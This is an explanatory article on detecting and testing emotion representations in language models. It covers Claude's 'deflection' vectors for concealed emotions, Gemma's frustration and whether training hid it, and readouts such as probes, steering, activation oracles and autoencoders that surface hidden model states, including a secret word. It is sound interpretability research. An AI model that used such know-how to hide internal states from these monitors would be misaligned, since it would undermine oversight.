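| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

Chance would be 6.7%. On these figures, the classifier seems to detect emotions the character never expresses, as a readout of a lasting state should. But its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages showed little emotion, so the researchers concluded that it had probably fitted quirks of the generated dialogues.

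This could have happened in at least two ways. First, the preamble states the emotion, and attention lets every later token draw on the preamble, so a classifier could do well by detecting traces of that description. Ordinary documents seldom contain such a description. Second, the model that wrote the dialogues was also given the emotion, which may have affected the story a sad character tells or the way she discusses other people. A neutral topic leaves the least room for this, and accuracy was lowest there. It was still almost six times chance, so even those dialogues contained some usable trace of the emotion.

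The test on ordinary documents isn't conclusive either. A detector of unexpressed emotion should sometimes score high on passages that don't look emotional, so the odd choice of passages doesn't show that it fails. The uniformly low scores are harder to reconcile with a working detector, because any large collection of text includes many people feeling strong emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues see two ways a lasting state could exist despite this result. The model might represent it in a nonlinear form, which a linear classifier would miss. Or the model might keep it only at earlier tokens, not the current one, and retrieve it when it becomes relevant.

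### How attention could preserve an emotion

The second possibility depends on how attention stores information. At each layer, the model computes two vectors from the hidden state of every token $j$: a key $k_j$, which determines when the token counts as relevant, and a value $c_j$, which is what the token contributes if it does. It keeps both for as long as the text remains in its context. The current token $i$ supplies a query $q_i$. In simplified form, attention then adds

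$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

to the current hidden state, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key.

Suppose a conversation has 100 tokens so far, and one early token has a value that extends 5 units in the fear direction. While the frightened character talks about the weather, the query matches all keys equally well. Every token gets a weight of 0.01, and the early token adds just 0.05 to the fear score. Then a friend asks what is wrong. Now the query matches the early token's key, so that its exponent is 6 while the others stay at 0. Its weight becomes

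$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 99} \approx 0.80$$

and it adds 4 to the fear score. A readout at the current token would show almost no fear during the talk about the weather and a lot of it at the question, although the information was available the whole time.

The test with two people in different moods suggests that models do something like this, since the friend's calmness returned at the word "her". Sofroniew and colleagues propose that Claude might keep a lasting emotional state for the Assistant this way, but they did not test it, and nobody has shown that it does. A test could block later tokens from attending to the passage where the emotion arose and check whether the Assistant's behaviour changes.

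Even a positive result would leave open whether this counts as a lasting emotion. A person who receives terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A model may store a character's sadness in earlier tokens the way it stores the character's surname, as information to look up when relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that brains maintain states through ongoing activity, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token. Persistence may therefore be the wrong requirement for an emotional state in a language model.

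### Emotion that stays decodable for hundreds of tokens

An earlier study, Zhang and Zhong's *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), seems to have found the lasting signal that Sofroniew and colleagues did not. Zhang and Zhong gave emotional messages in the style of Reddit posts to two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and let each model write a reply of up to 512 tokens. They then trained a classifier to identify the user's original emotion from the hidden state at a single token of the reply. The classifier also received the token's position, so it could use different rules early and late in the reply. They tested it up to the 400th token and could still detect the user's emotion after hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

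The classifier was picking up something about the user, or about how the model was responding to the user, so its results do not show that the Assistant stays angry. In a separate experiment with the same models, Qwen's replies to angry messages expressed anger in only about 18% of cases, and LLaMA's in 16%. Their replies to joyful messages expressed joy in 81% and 58% of cases, respectively. The models therefore echoed joy far more often than anger, yet the trace of joy faded sooner.

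Zhang and Zhong suggest that this happens because a chat model responds to anger or fear with a long stretch of soothing, sympathetic or explanatory text, but acknowledges good news in a sentence and moves on. If so, the words of the reply may be enough to reveal the user's emotion. The result could also come from attention back to the user's message, or from an other-speaker direction of the kind found in Claude. The study has no control that separates these explanations. A classifier given only the reply's text would show how much the hidden states add.

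The labels, which another language model assigned, are also a weak point. The paper's example of a sad message seems to express admiration: "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

The two studies are compatible. Zhang and Zhong asked whether any trace of the user's emotion remains in the reply, and they tested their classifier on messages from the same collection they trained it on. Sofroniew and colleagues' classifier also did well on that kind of test and failed only on ordinary documents. They also set a stricter target, a general signal of a character's own emotion that is present whether or not it affects the next words. Clues about how the user felt can persist for hundreds of tokens even in a model that lacks such a signal.

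### Emotions that a character conceals

A readout that tracks the emotion relevant to the next words may miss one that a character is concealing. To look for concealed emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a preamble gives a character one emotion and the character displays another. In one, Cameron has just lost a third promotion and is privately desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got the job will do well. The researchers used 15 emotions, which made 210 pairs of felt and displayed emotion, and generated 100 dialogues for each pair. They then averaged the model's hidden states across dialogues with the same concealed emotion, and otherwise followed the method they had used for stories.

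Each of the resulting vectors represents an emotion that the situation suggests but the speaker does not express, which is not quite the same as a hidden emotion. The researchers therefore call them emotion deflection vectors. The one for anger scores high when people say "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations where they might well be angry. The one for desperation scores high on a character who brushes off a question by saying it's just family stuff. The vectors for concealed positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people less often have reason to hide joy.

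The deflection vector for an emotion has very little similarity to the story-based vector for the same emotion. It is closer to the vectors for what people tend to display instead. For example, anger deflection is closer to "docile" and "hurt". But after the researchers removed almost everything the deflection vectors shared with the story vectors, about 80% of their length remained, and they still favoured words for the concealed emotion.

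Adding these deflection vectors during generation also has a different effect from subtracting ordinary emotion vectors. In one example, David is grieving for his grandmother and a friend offers help. Without steering, he says he feels lost. With the sadness deflection vector added, he says he is fine and just needs to be alone. With the story-based sadness vector subtracted, he is excited and glad to see the friend. The difference is less clear in another example, where adding anger deflection made a furious husband say how hurt he was, which is closer to a change of emotion than to a denial.

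When users complain about the AI, Claude usually answers calmly. During these answers the anger deflection score is high, but the ordinary anger score is not. This could mean that Claude is secretly angry, but it fits equally well if the model merely represents the reply as one where anger would be natural and the speaker stays composed. An actor playing a patient shop assistant needs the same information. When Claude reads about an injustice, by contrast, it expresses its disapproval openly and the anger deflection score stays low.

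### Whether training against distress changes the state or the wording

If a model can represent anger without expressing it, training it to sound calm might only teach it to conceal its distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B, a chat model that expresses unusual distress under pressure. They gave it unsolvable number puzzles and rejected each answer. Another language model rated the frustration in its replies from 0 to 10. The average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Counting a rating of at least 5 as strong negative emotion, over 70% of Gemma's eight-turn runs showed it, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. In the most extreme cases, Gemma replied with capital letters and strings of sad faces.

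Much of this tendency seems to come from post-training. When given the start of a reply, the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continued it with similar levels of frustration, but post-training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. In Claude, post-training raised the scores for "brooding" and "gloomy" at the colon and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". Sofroniew and colleagues found much the same pattern of changes on neutral questions as on distressing ones (r = 0.90). A model's trained weights can therefore give it a lasting temperament even if no emotional state persists from token to token.

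Soligo and colleagues made Gemma's replies calmer with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other. They used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated answer to the same puzzle. Training on calm answers alone had not worked. After training on the pairs, the share of replies rated at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including ones without puzzles.

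They then checked whether the training had changed more than Gemma's wording. First, they repeated it with only some layers allowed to change. Changing the last 20 layers was not enough, but changing only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as changing all of them. If the training had only taught Gemma to choose calmer words, changing the final layers should have been enough. The test shows which layers the training has to change, but not what changes in them.

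For the second check, an internal readout, Soligo and colleagues compared hidden states with the output vectors of about 1,200 emotion words, grouped into six basic emotions, and measured how far the scores rose above their level in ordinary chats. In the original model's middle layers, scores for negative emotions were elevated even before the first emotional words appeared. Averaged over 12 frustrated conversations, the scores peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the retrained one. In one conversation they followed from start to finish, the original model's anger score was high from early on and gave way to sadness. When the retrained model processed the same text, its scores for these emotions never rose above 0.2.

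So the training did lower the internal readout as well as the wording. Both models were processing the same frustrated replies, so calmer text can't explain the difference. But the readout is not fully independent of the wording. It measures how strongly a hidden state points towards emotion words, and training a model not to write such words might reduce that directly. In Claude, though, the deflection vectors for negative emotions also point towards words for the concealed emotion. If Gemma works similarly, hidden anger should have left a trace in this readout, so the drop is some evidence against concealment. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that no detector of hidden emotion can be checked against a known correct answer. They could not run the test on Gemini because its internals are not public.

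Soligo and colleagues also tested whether the retrained model could recover from distress already in the text. They took extremely frustrated replies, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased what was left and had the model continue. In 38% of cases, the continuation was again rated at least 5, about as often as with the base model. The training kept Gemma from becoming desperate but didn't help it recover once the preceding text was already desperate. None of the other models they tested recovered consistently either. An apparent mood that builds over eight turns may therefore persist largely through the transcript, with each new reply continuing the distress already there.

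## Testing whether the model uses what the readout detects

Retraining Gemma made its replies calmer and also lowered the negative emotion in its hidden states, but this doesn't show that the change in hidden states caused the calmer replies. A readout can be perfectly accurate even when the model doesn't use what the readout detects. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, both 1 for frightened text and 0 for calm text, and the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first number is always right, but changing that number never changes the output.

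Researchers have found cases close to this in real models. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear readout detected from Gemma's hidden states whether a prompt described a gambler's result as settled or only on paper, a distinction that affects how much risk people take, but steering failed to control the model's choices. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting errors on medical questions and correcting them by steering.

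Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They ranked the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to them. Only 22 entries were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing entries that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for entries that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random entries. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the sensitivity ranking selects entries that affect the answer. Still, removing the probe-only entries shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, so the entries that most affect a probe's reading can have little effect on the model's answers.

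### Checks on the probe

The weakest tests leave the model alone and ask only whether the probe detects what it should. A flexible classifier with enough data can learn almost any set of labels, so high accuracy may reflect memorisation. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying parts of speech, so they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a second probe to predict it. The difference in accuracy is called selectivity:

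$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

For emotions, a researcher could assign a random emotion to each of the 100 story topics. If the probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, it can learn nearly anything, so the 90% means little. Scores of 85% on the real labels and 20% on the random ones would be much more convincing. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, a reason to prefer simple readouts.

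Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task only memorises, so the task looks nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read from a model with random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so low selectivity is a reason to suspect memorisation but doesn't measure how much occurred.

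Newer controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success on a problem from a hidden state. Success rates differ by token position, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but otherwise made the labels random. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The same method would suit the conversations in which Gemma grew more frustrated with every turn, since a "frustration" probe might only be detecting the turn number.

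A probe should also work on kinds of text that were not in its training set. The 15-emotion classifier for Claude did well on held-out dialogues but failed on ordinary documents. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, had more success with two small Qwen2.5 models. They computed directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with emotion labels, and scored tweets along them. A classifier given only these eight scores could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. Random directions gave 53 to 54%, and the full hidden state gave 92 to 93%. The directions carry information about tone in texts unlike those they came from, but the classifier is separate from the model, and the model may not use the same information.

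In the most demanding of these checks, Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts that differ only in a number that changes how alarming the situation is. In the Tylenol test, the user has taken either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. The early layers show no systematic difference in the "terrified" score at the digit that differs. The gap grows in later layers, where it is largest at the colon just before the Assistant's reply.

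Emotional wording can't explain this result, because the messages share every word and the user sounds equally cheerful in both. But a direction for danger, medical emergencies or large numbers would give the same result. Testing cases where a larger number is good news could rule out the large-number explanation. The peak at the colon shows that the information is present where the reply begins, but not that the reply depends on it.

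### Removing a direction

If a model relies on an emotion representation, deleting it should make something worse. Elazar and colleagues called this kind of test amnesic probing. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), they removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. To remove a single direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher computes

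$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

which sets the score along $v$ to zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that determines a model's output language, resets the score to its average instead. This is safer if a score of zero would itself be unusual.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a direction doesn't necessarily delete the information. If two numbers in the hidden state both encode fear, deleting the first breaks a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, deleted the direction a probe had found, and then trained a new probe. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. So a network that still does its task after the deletion may be using the surviving copy, and one that fails may have depended only on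 the information in the deleted format.

Jiang addresses this by training a probe, deleting its direction, and repeating until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all these directions reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to their starting accuracy, whereas deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of the representations had looked irrelevant when Jiang deleted only one direction. The method can still miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

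Emotion vectors are especially prone to this problem because many of them overlap. If the vectors for "afraid" and "terrified" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing "afraid" from a hidden state of length 5 in the "terrified" direction still leaves a "terrified" score of $5 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 1.8$.

Khan and colleagues removed all eight of their emotion directions at once, at every token of a tweet, and had the model judge whether the tweet was positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger, while removing random directions reduced it by less than one point. But this comparison is unfair, because hidden states have much larger components along the emotion directions, so removing those directions changes the states much more. When the emotion removal was scaled down to the size of the random one, it lowered accuracy by only 2.4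 points more than the random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger, where the result was borderline. On movie reviews, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The scaled-down version is fairer, but judging by the average sizes of the changes, it removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. So it shows that the judgement is more sensitive to these directions than to random ones, but it doesn't show how well the model would do without them.

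### Adding a direction

Steering tests whether the output changes in the way the emotion would change it. The test needs random vectors of the same length for comparison, because any large push changes something. Khan and colleagues steered with a vector that runs from the negative emotions to the positive ones, scaled to 5% of the hidden state's length. On tweets, this shifted the larger model's log-odds of answering "positive" rather than "negative" by 1.21. The largest shift from any of 50 random vectors was 0.59.

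That result depended on removing the directions that vary most in neutral text. Without this step, the emotion vector's effect was 0.28, well within the range of the random vectors. The step had made little difference in Claude, but in these Qwen models a single direction accounts for over 99% of the variance in neutral text. A steering test may therefore fail because the vector is poor, even if the model does use the emotion.

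*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that, in models that process images as well as text, emotion vectors raised the probability of the matching emotion and on average lowered that of the others. Random vectors of the same length did not reproduce this pattern. This selectivity is better evidence than a large effect, which a vector can also produce by breaking the model. When Choi and Weber steered along an axis from joy to anger, three raters who didn't know the conditions agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered towards joy but became mostly garbled profanity when steered towards anger.

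Null results can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that recovered the truth perfectly, though small amounts of steering along its direction had no effect in two settings. In one of them, the model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength, but it had given none before steering either, so the test could only have detected an increase.

### The preference experiment

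Sofroniew and colleagues combined reading and steering in an experiment on Claude's preferences. They wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful and social tasks to aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones, and asked the model which of two activities it would prefer. They tested all 4,032 ordered pairs (64 × 63), so each activity appeared as both option A and option B against every other. They began the model's reply with an opening bracket and compared its scores for the tokens "A" and "B".

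From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity. Elo is a rating system from chess, and on its usual scale an option rated $R_A$ should beat one rated $R_B$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

In separate prompts, the researchers asked how the Assistant would feel about each activity and measured the emotion scores on the words naming it. The "blissful" score correlated with Elo at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between acceptable and harmful activities. Without the 16 misaligned and unsafe activities, the correlations calculated from the published values are only about 0.49 and −0.51. There are also clear exceptions. "Work on something you find genuinely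 boring" has one of the higher "blissful" scores and the second-lowest "hostile" score, but the model ranks it well below average.

To test steering, the researchers split the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector to the hidden states of the words naming the activities in one group, left the other group alone, and repeated all the comparisons. The vector was half as long as a typical hidden state, and they added it in the middle layers. The steered activities gained 212 Elo points on average with "blissful" and lost 303 with "hostile". On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of winning a comparison would have a 77% chance after gaining 212 points and a 15% chance after losing 303.

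They did this with 35 emotion vectors. The more strongly an emotion's score had correlated with preference in the unsteered model, the more steering with that emotion shifted preferences in the same direction (r = 0.85).

### Why the agreement is better evidence than either half

The correlations alone could have a common cause. Training might make Claude both avoid fraud and associate it with hostility, without the hostility representation influencing its choice. The steering results alone could be side effects of a large disturbance. But a common cause would not explain why steering works at all, and side effects would not explain why 35 vectors shift preferences in proportion to correlations measured beforehand without steering.

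A little algebra makes clear what the 0.85 compares. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state for activity $i$ and $R_i$ its Elo score, with averages $\bar h$ and $\bar R$. Up to scaling, an emotion vector's correlation with preference is

$$v \cdot c, \qquad c = \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(h_i - \bar h)$$

If preferences respond roughly linearly to steering, adding $\alpha v$ changes them by $\alpha\, v \cdot g$, where $g$ is the direction in which changing the hidden state most increases preference for an activity. The vector $c$ describes how the hidden states of preferred activities differ from the rest. If $v \cdot c$ and $v \cdot g$ rise and fall together across many emotions, $c$ and $g$ point in similar directions within the space that the emotion vectors span, so the model's choices respond to what the readout detects.

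The 35 emotions are not 35 independent tests, though. An emotion's correlation with preference depends largely on how pleasant the emotion is (r = 0.76 with valence ratings by a language model). If all the vectors lay along a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant, $c$ and $g$ could only point in the same or opposite directions along it, and the 35 results would amount to one. Sofroniew and colleagues also chose the emotions to include both positive and negative correlations, which makes a high r easier to reach. The experiment is good evidence that valence influences Claude's stated preferences, but much weaker evidence that bliss and pride each have their own effect.

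The steering was also very strong. When they asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people and added "blissful" at strength 0.3, it called the activity delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. Part of the 212-point gain may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was. In normal processing, the "blissful" scores of the 64 activities only range from −0.019 to 0.038. If these scores are fractions of the hidden state's length, as their size suggests, steering at 0.5 was almost nine times the width of that range.

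The correlations were about the same across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers may select the preferred option based on the valence of the emotions active on its words. Jiang found a similar mismatch in every pretrained model tested, with probes working best several layers after the one where deletion did the most damage. The layer where an emotion is easiest to read therefore doesn't reliably show where the model uses it.

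### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can produce the expected change by a route that plays no part in the model's ordinary processing. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They studied activation patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one input into another. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for frightened text and −1 for calm text, but no later layer reads it. The second number is always 0, but later layers would react if it changed. A researcher now takes the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and copies its score from the frightened state (1, 0) to the calm state (−1, 0). The two scores differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

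$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the output changes as if the text were frightening, although fear never affects that number in normal use. The direction detects fear through one number and changes the output through the other. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that behaves this way in a real language model, and the problem also occurred when they copied 100 directions at once.

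Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed that the pathway was dormant. The debate has since widened to whether interventions push hidden states outside their normal range, and Grant and colleagues (2026) showed that they can. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) suggest comparing any such intervention with copying the whole hidden state, which involves no choice of direction. In the example, copying the whole state gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output, which reveals the illusion.

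They also prove that if a hidden state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. Directions trained to have a large effect often have a larger one than the whole state, and on one benchmark their median effect was two to three times as large. Training the direction to match a target effect instead removed most of the excess.

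Emotion vectors are averages of hidden states, so nobody has trained them to have a large effect. But a researcher can exceed the natural range by choosing a high steering strength. A better test would use the two Tylenol messages. The researcher would copy the whole hidden state from the 8,000 mg version into the 1,000 mg version, then separately copy only its score along "terrified", and compare the replies. If the score alone made the reply more alarmed, but no more than the whole state did, that would show that a difference of natural size affects the reply.

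### What else the vector carries

A vector can also change the output through a topic or style that came along with the emotion. To check for leftover story content, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude while asking it "What just happened?" Claude replied that it had no information about what had happened, and it did not invent events from the stories. The vectors sometimes affected its style, and with "angry" it wrote "THIS" in capitals. The check makes story plots an unlikely explanation for the steering effects, but it can't separate an emotion from the way people usually write when they feel it.

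General positivity is harder to rule out as an explanation. In Khan and colleagues' models, between 41 and 67% of the squared length of a direction computed from positive and negative texts lay within the space of the eight emotion vectors, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. They conclude that their results do not establish a specifically emotional mechanism. Random vectors are too weak a control because they contain hardly any sentiment. A stricter test would steer the model with a sentiment vector of the same length and look for effects that only the emotion vector has. For example, fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear should make a character more likely to retreat and anger should make it more likely to attack.

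### Sufficient is not necessary

A clean steering result shows only that a direction can change the output. The preference experiment shows that adding the bliss direction is enough to make an activity more attractive to Claude, but Claude might rank the activities in the same order without its emotion representations, for instance because it has separately learned which requests to refuse. The experiment did not test this by removing them. Such a test would have to remove the representations of all the related emotions, confirm that no new probe can detect them, and check that the model can still identify each activity. If the ranking then changed much more than after an equally large random removal, that would be evidence that Claude's preferences depend on its emotion representations.

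| Test | Claim it supports | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The probe does more than memorise | The control score also depends on the hidden states |
| New kinds of text | The readout isn't tied to its training set | It detects general tone instead of the emotion |
| One changed number | The readout reflects what the text implies | It detects danger, or just large numbers |
| Removing one direction | The output depends on that direction | The same information survives elsewhere |
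| Removing directions until no new probe works | The model needs the information | Related information disappears too, or a nonlinear copy remains |
| Adding a direction | The direction can change the output | The push is unnaturally strong or uses an abnormal pathway |
| Comparing readings with steering effects over many emotions | The output responds to what the readout detects | One shared factor, such as valence, explains the agreement |
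| Copying one direction's score between similar prompts, with the whole state as reference | A difference of natural size affects the output | The prompts differ in more than the emotion |

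## Readouts that answer in words

The readouts tested so far return scores for emotions that a researcher listed in advance. When a user complains to Claude and the anger deflection score rises, a person still has to interpret the change. A description such as "angry customer, support agent about to answer politely" would show whose anger it is and how it relates to the reply. It could also include an emotion that isn't on the list of 171.

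Descriptions can also reveal things nobody thought to test for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a second model to describe its hidden states in words, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led them to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. They find it hard to imagine a question prepared in advance that would have led them to this data.

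A capable language model can write a convincing description of a hidden state from very little information. A linear readout computes a single dot product, so a high fear score has to come from the hidden state, even if the direction turns out to represent danger instead. A language model can also draw on what it has learned about people. If it can decode from a hidden state only that somebody's dog has died, it can still write "deep grief", whether or not the target model (the one under study) represents grief.

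### Training on questions with known answers

The simplest approach is to insert a hidden state into a copy of the model, in place of a word's embedding, and ask the copy what the "word" means. Patchscopes and SelfIE do this without any training. They are often brittle, because a hidden state from the middle layers is quite unlike the embeddings the first layer normally receives. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) therefore trains the copy to answer questions about hidden states.

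To do this, they needed hidden states with known answers, so they made some. They put an instruction in front of an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" A stronger model then wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate." They recorded the target's hidden states $H$ at layer 15, fed them into the copy at its input, and trained the copy's parameters $\phi$ to make the right answer $a$ to each question $q$ as likely as possible:

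$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\phi(a \mid H, q)\right]$$

The data comprised 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 examples in which the instruction supplied some information.

A decoder trained this way could simply read the word "pirate" from the instruction's tokens. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues sometimes gave the decoder only the hidden states for "What color is the sky?" That question doesn't mention pirates, so the decoder has to use whatever information attention has carried over from the instruction.

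In one test, the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was instructed to respond as a famous person or fictional character. The decoder received hidden states from the user's messages only, but it identified the persona more often than GPT-4, which received the full conversation without that instruction. The decoder led by 2.7 percentage points on a mixed list of 25 personas and by 18.7 points on a list of 25 scientists, where the conversation alone often fits several people. For example, hints about codebreaking could fit Claude Shannon or Alan Turing. SelfIE, which is untrained, scored more than 75 points below the decoder on both lists.

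The recipe would be easy to adapt to emotion. A researcher could tell the model to be furious but hide it, ask it about the sky, and train the decoder to answer "furious". But every known answer would then come from an instruction, so the decoder might learn only to detect traces of instructions. The 15-emotion classifier for Claude may have failed on ordinary documents for a similar reason. A decoder trained on instructed fury might also miss Gemma's frustration when it fails the same puzzle eight times, because nobody told it to be frustrated.

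### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added classification tasks to the decoder's training, along with a task that needs no labels, in which the decoder predicts the text around a hidden state. Each addition improved results on tests far from the training data. They call the resulting decoders activation oracles.

One of their targets had been fine-tuned to play Taboo, where it had to lead the user to a secret word ("tree") without saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the word. This is better evidence than the persona test that the oracle can read something inside the model, because the target had learned the word in training and no instruction contained it. The oracle could still have inferred the word from the target's hints, so a fair comparison would show the same conversation to a reader without access to the hidden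 states.

An oracle's answer also depends on how the researcher words the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on Pan and colleagues' data, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than those in unprompted descriptions, because a question gives the oracle something to build a story around. "Why is the assistant afraid?" would be a bad test for fear because it assumes the assistant is afraid. A researcher could reduce the problem by asking about every emotion in the same words and comparing the answers with those for neutral text.

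Part of this unreliability may come from the training recipe, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe as minimal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems in the LatentQA data and proposes using a better set of conversations, hidden states from several layers and tokens, and text that the target wrote. It also describes a problem that better data may not solve. An oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden states and answer from that text alone, and its answers would look the same as those of an oracle that had read the target's state.

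### Training without known answers

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need anyone to know the right answer, because the training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the hidden state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, explains that it uses three copies of the same model. One is the target, which stays frozen. The other two become the activation verbalizer (AV), which writes the description, and the activation reconstructor (AR). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have them work as follows:

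1. The target processes ordinary text. The researchers record its hidden states at one layer $l$ and scale each to length 1. For the Claude models, they chose a layer two thirds of the way through, about where Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their emotion readings.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. One token's embedding in this prompt is replaced by the hidden state $h$, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$.
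3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the first $l$ layers, processes $z$. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its hidden state at the last token into an estimate of $h$.

If this process starts from plain copies, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer hidden state as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off text snippets at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, telling it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". They train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the summaries.

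They then train both models together to minimise the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV_\phi(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR_\theta(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the verbalizer and the reconstructor. For the reconstructor, this is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and hidden states as targets. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it happens to sample, so the researchers use reinforcement learning, with the reward

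$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - AR_\theta(z)\rVert^2$$

In the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and the training favours those that give lower reconstruction error than the rest of the group. Suppose three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer's update makes the first more likely and the last less likely, while the reconstructor takes a step towards lower error on all three. Neither update includes a test of whether the descriptions are true. The training also applies a logarithm to the reward and penalises the verbalizer if its word probabilities drift too far, which helps keep the text readable.

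They report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

If hidden states differ from their mean $\bar h$ by an average squared distance of 0.5, and their reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

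The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. By comparison, reading an emotion vector takes one dot product per token.

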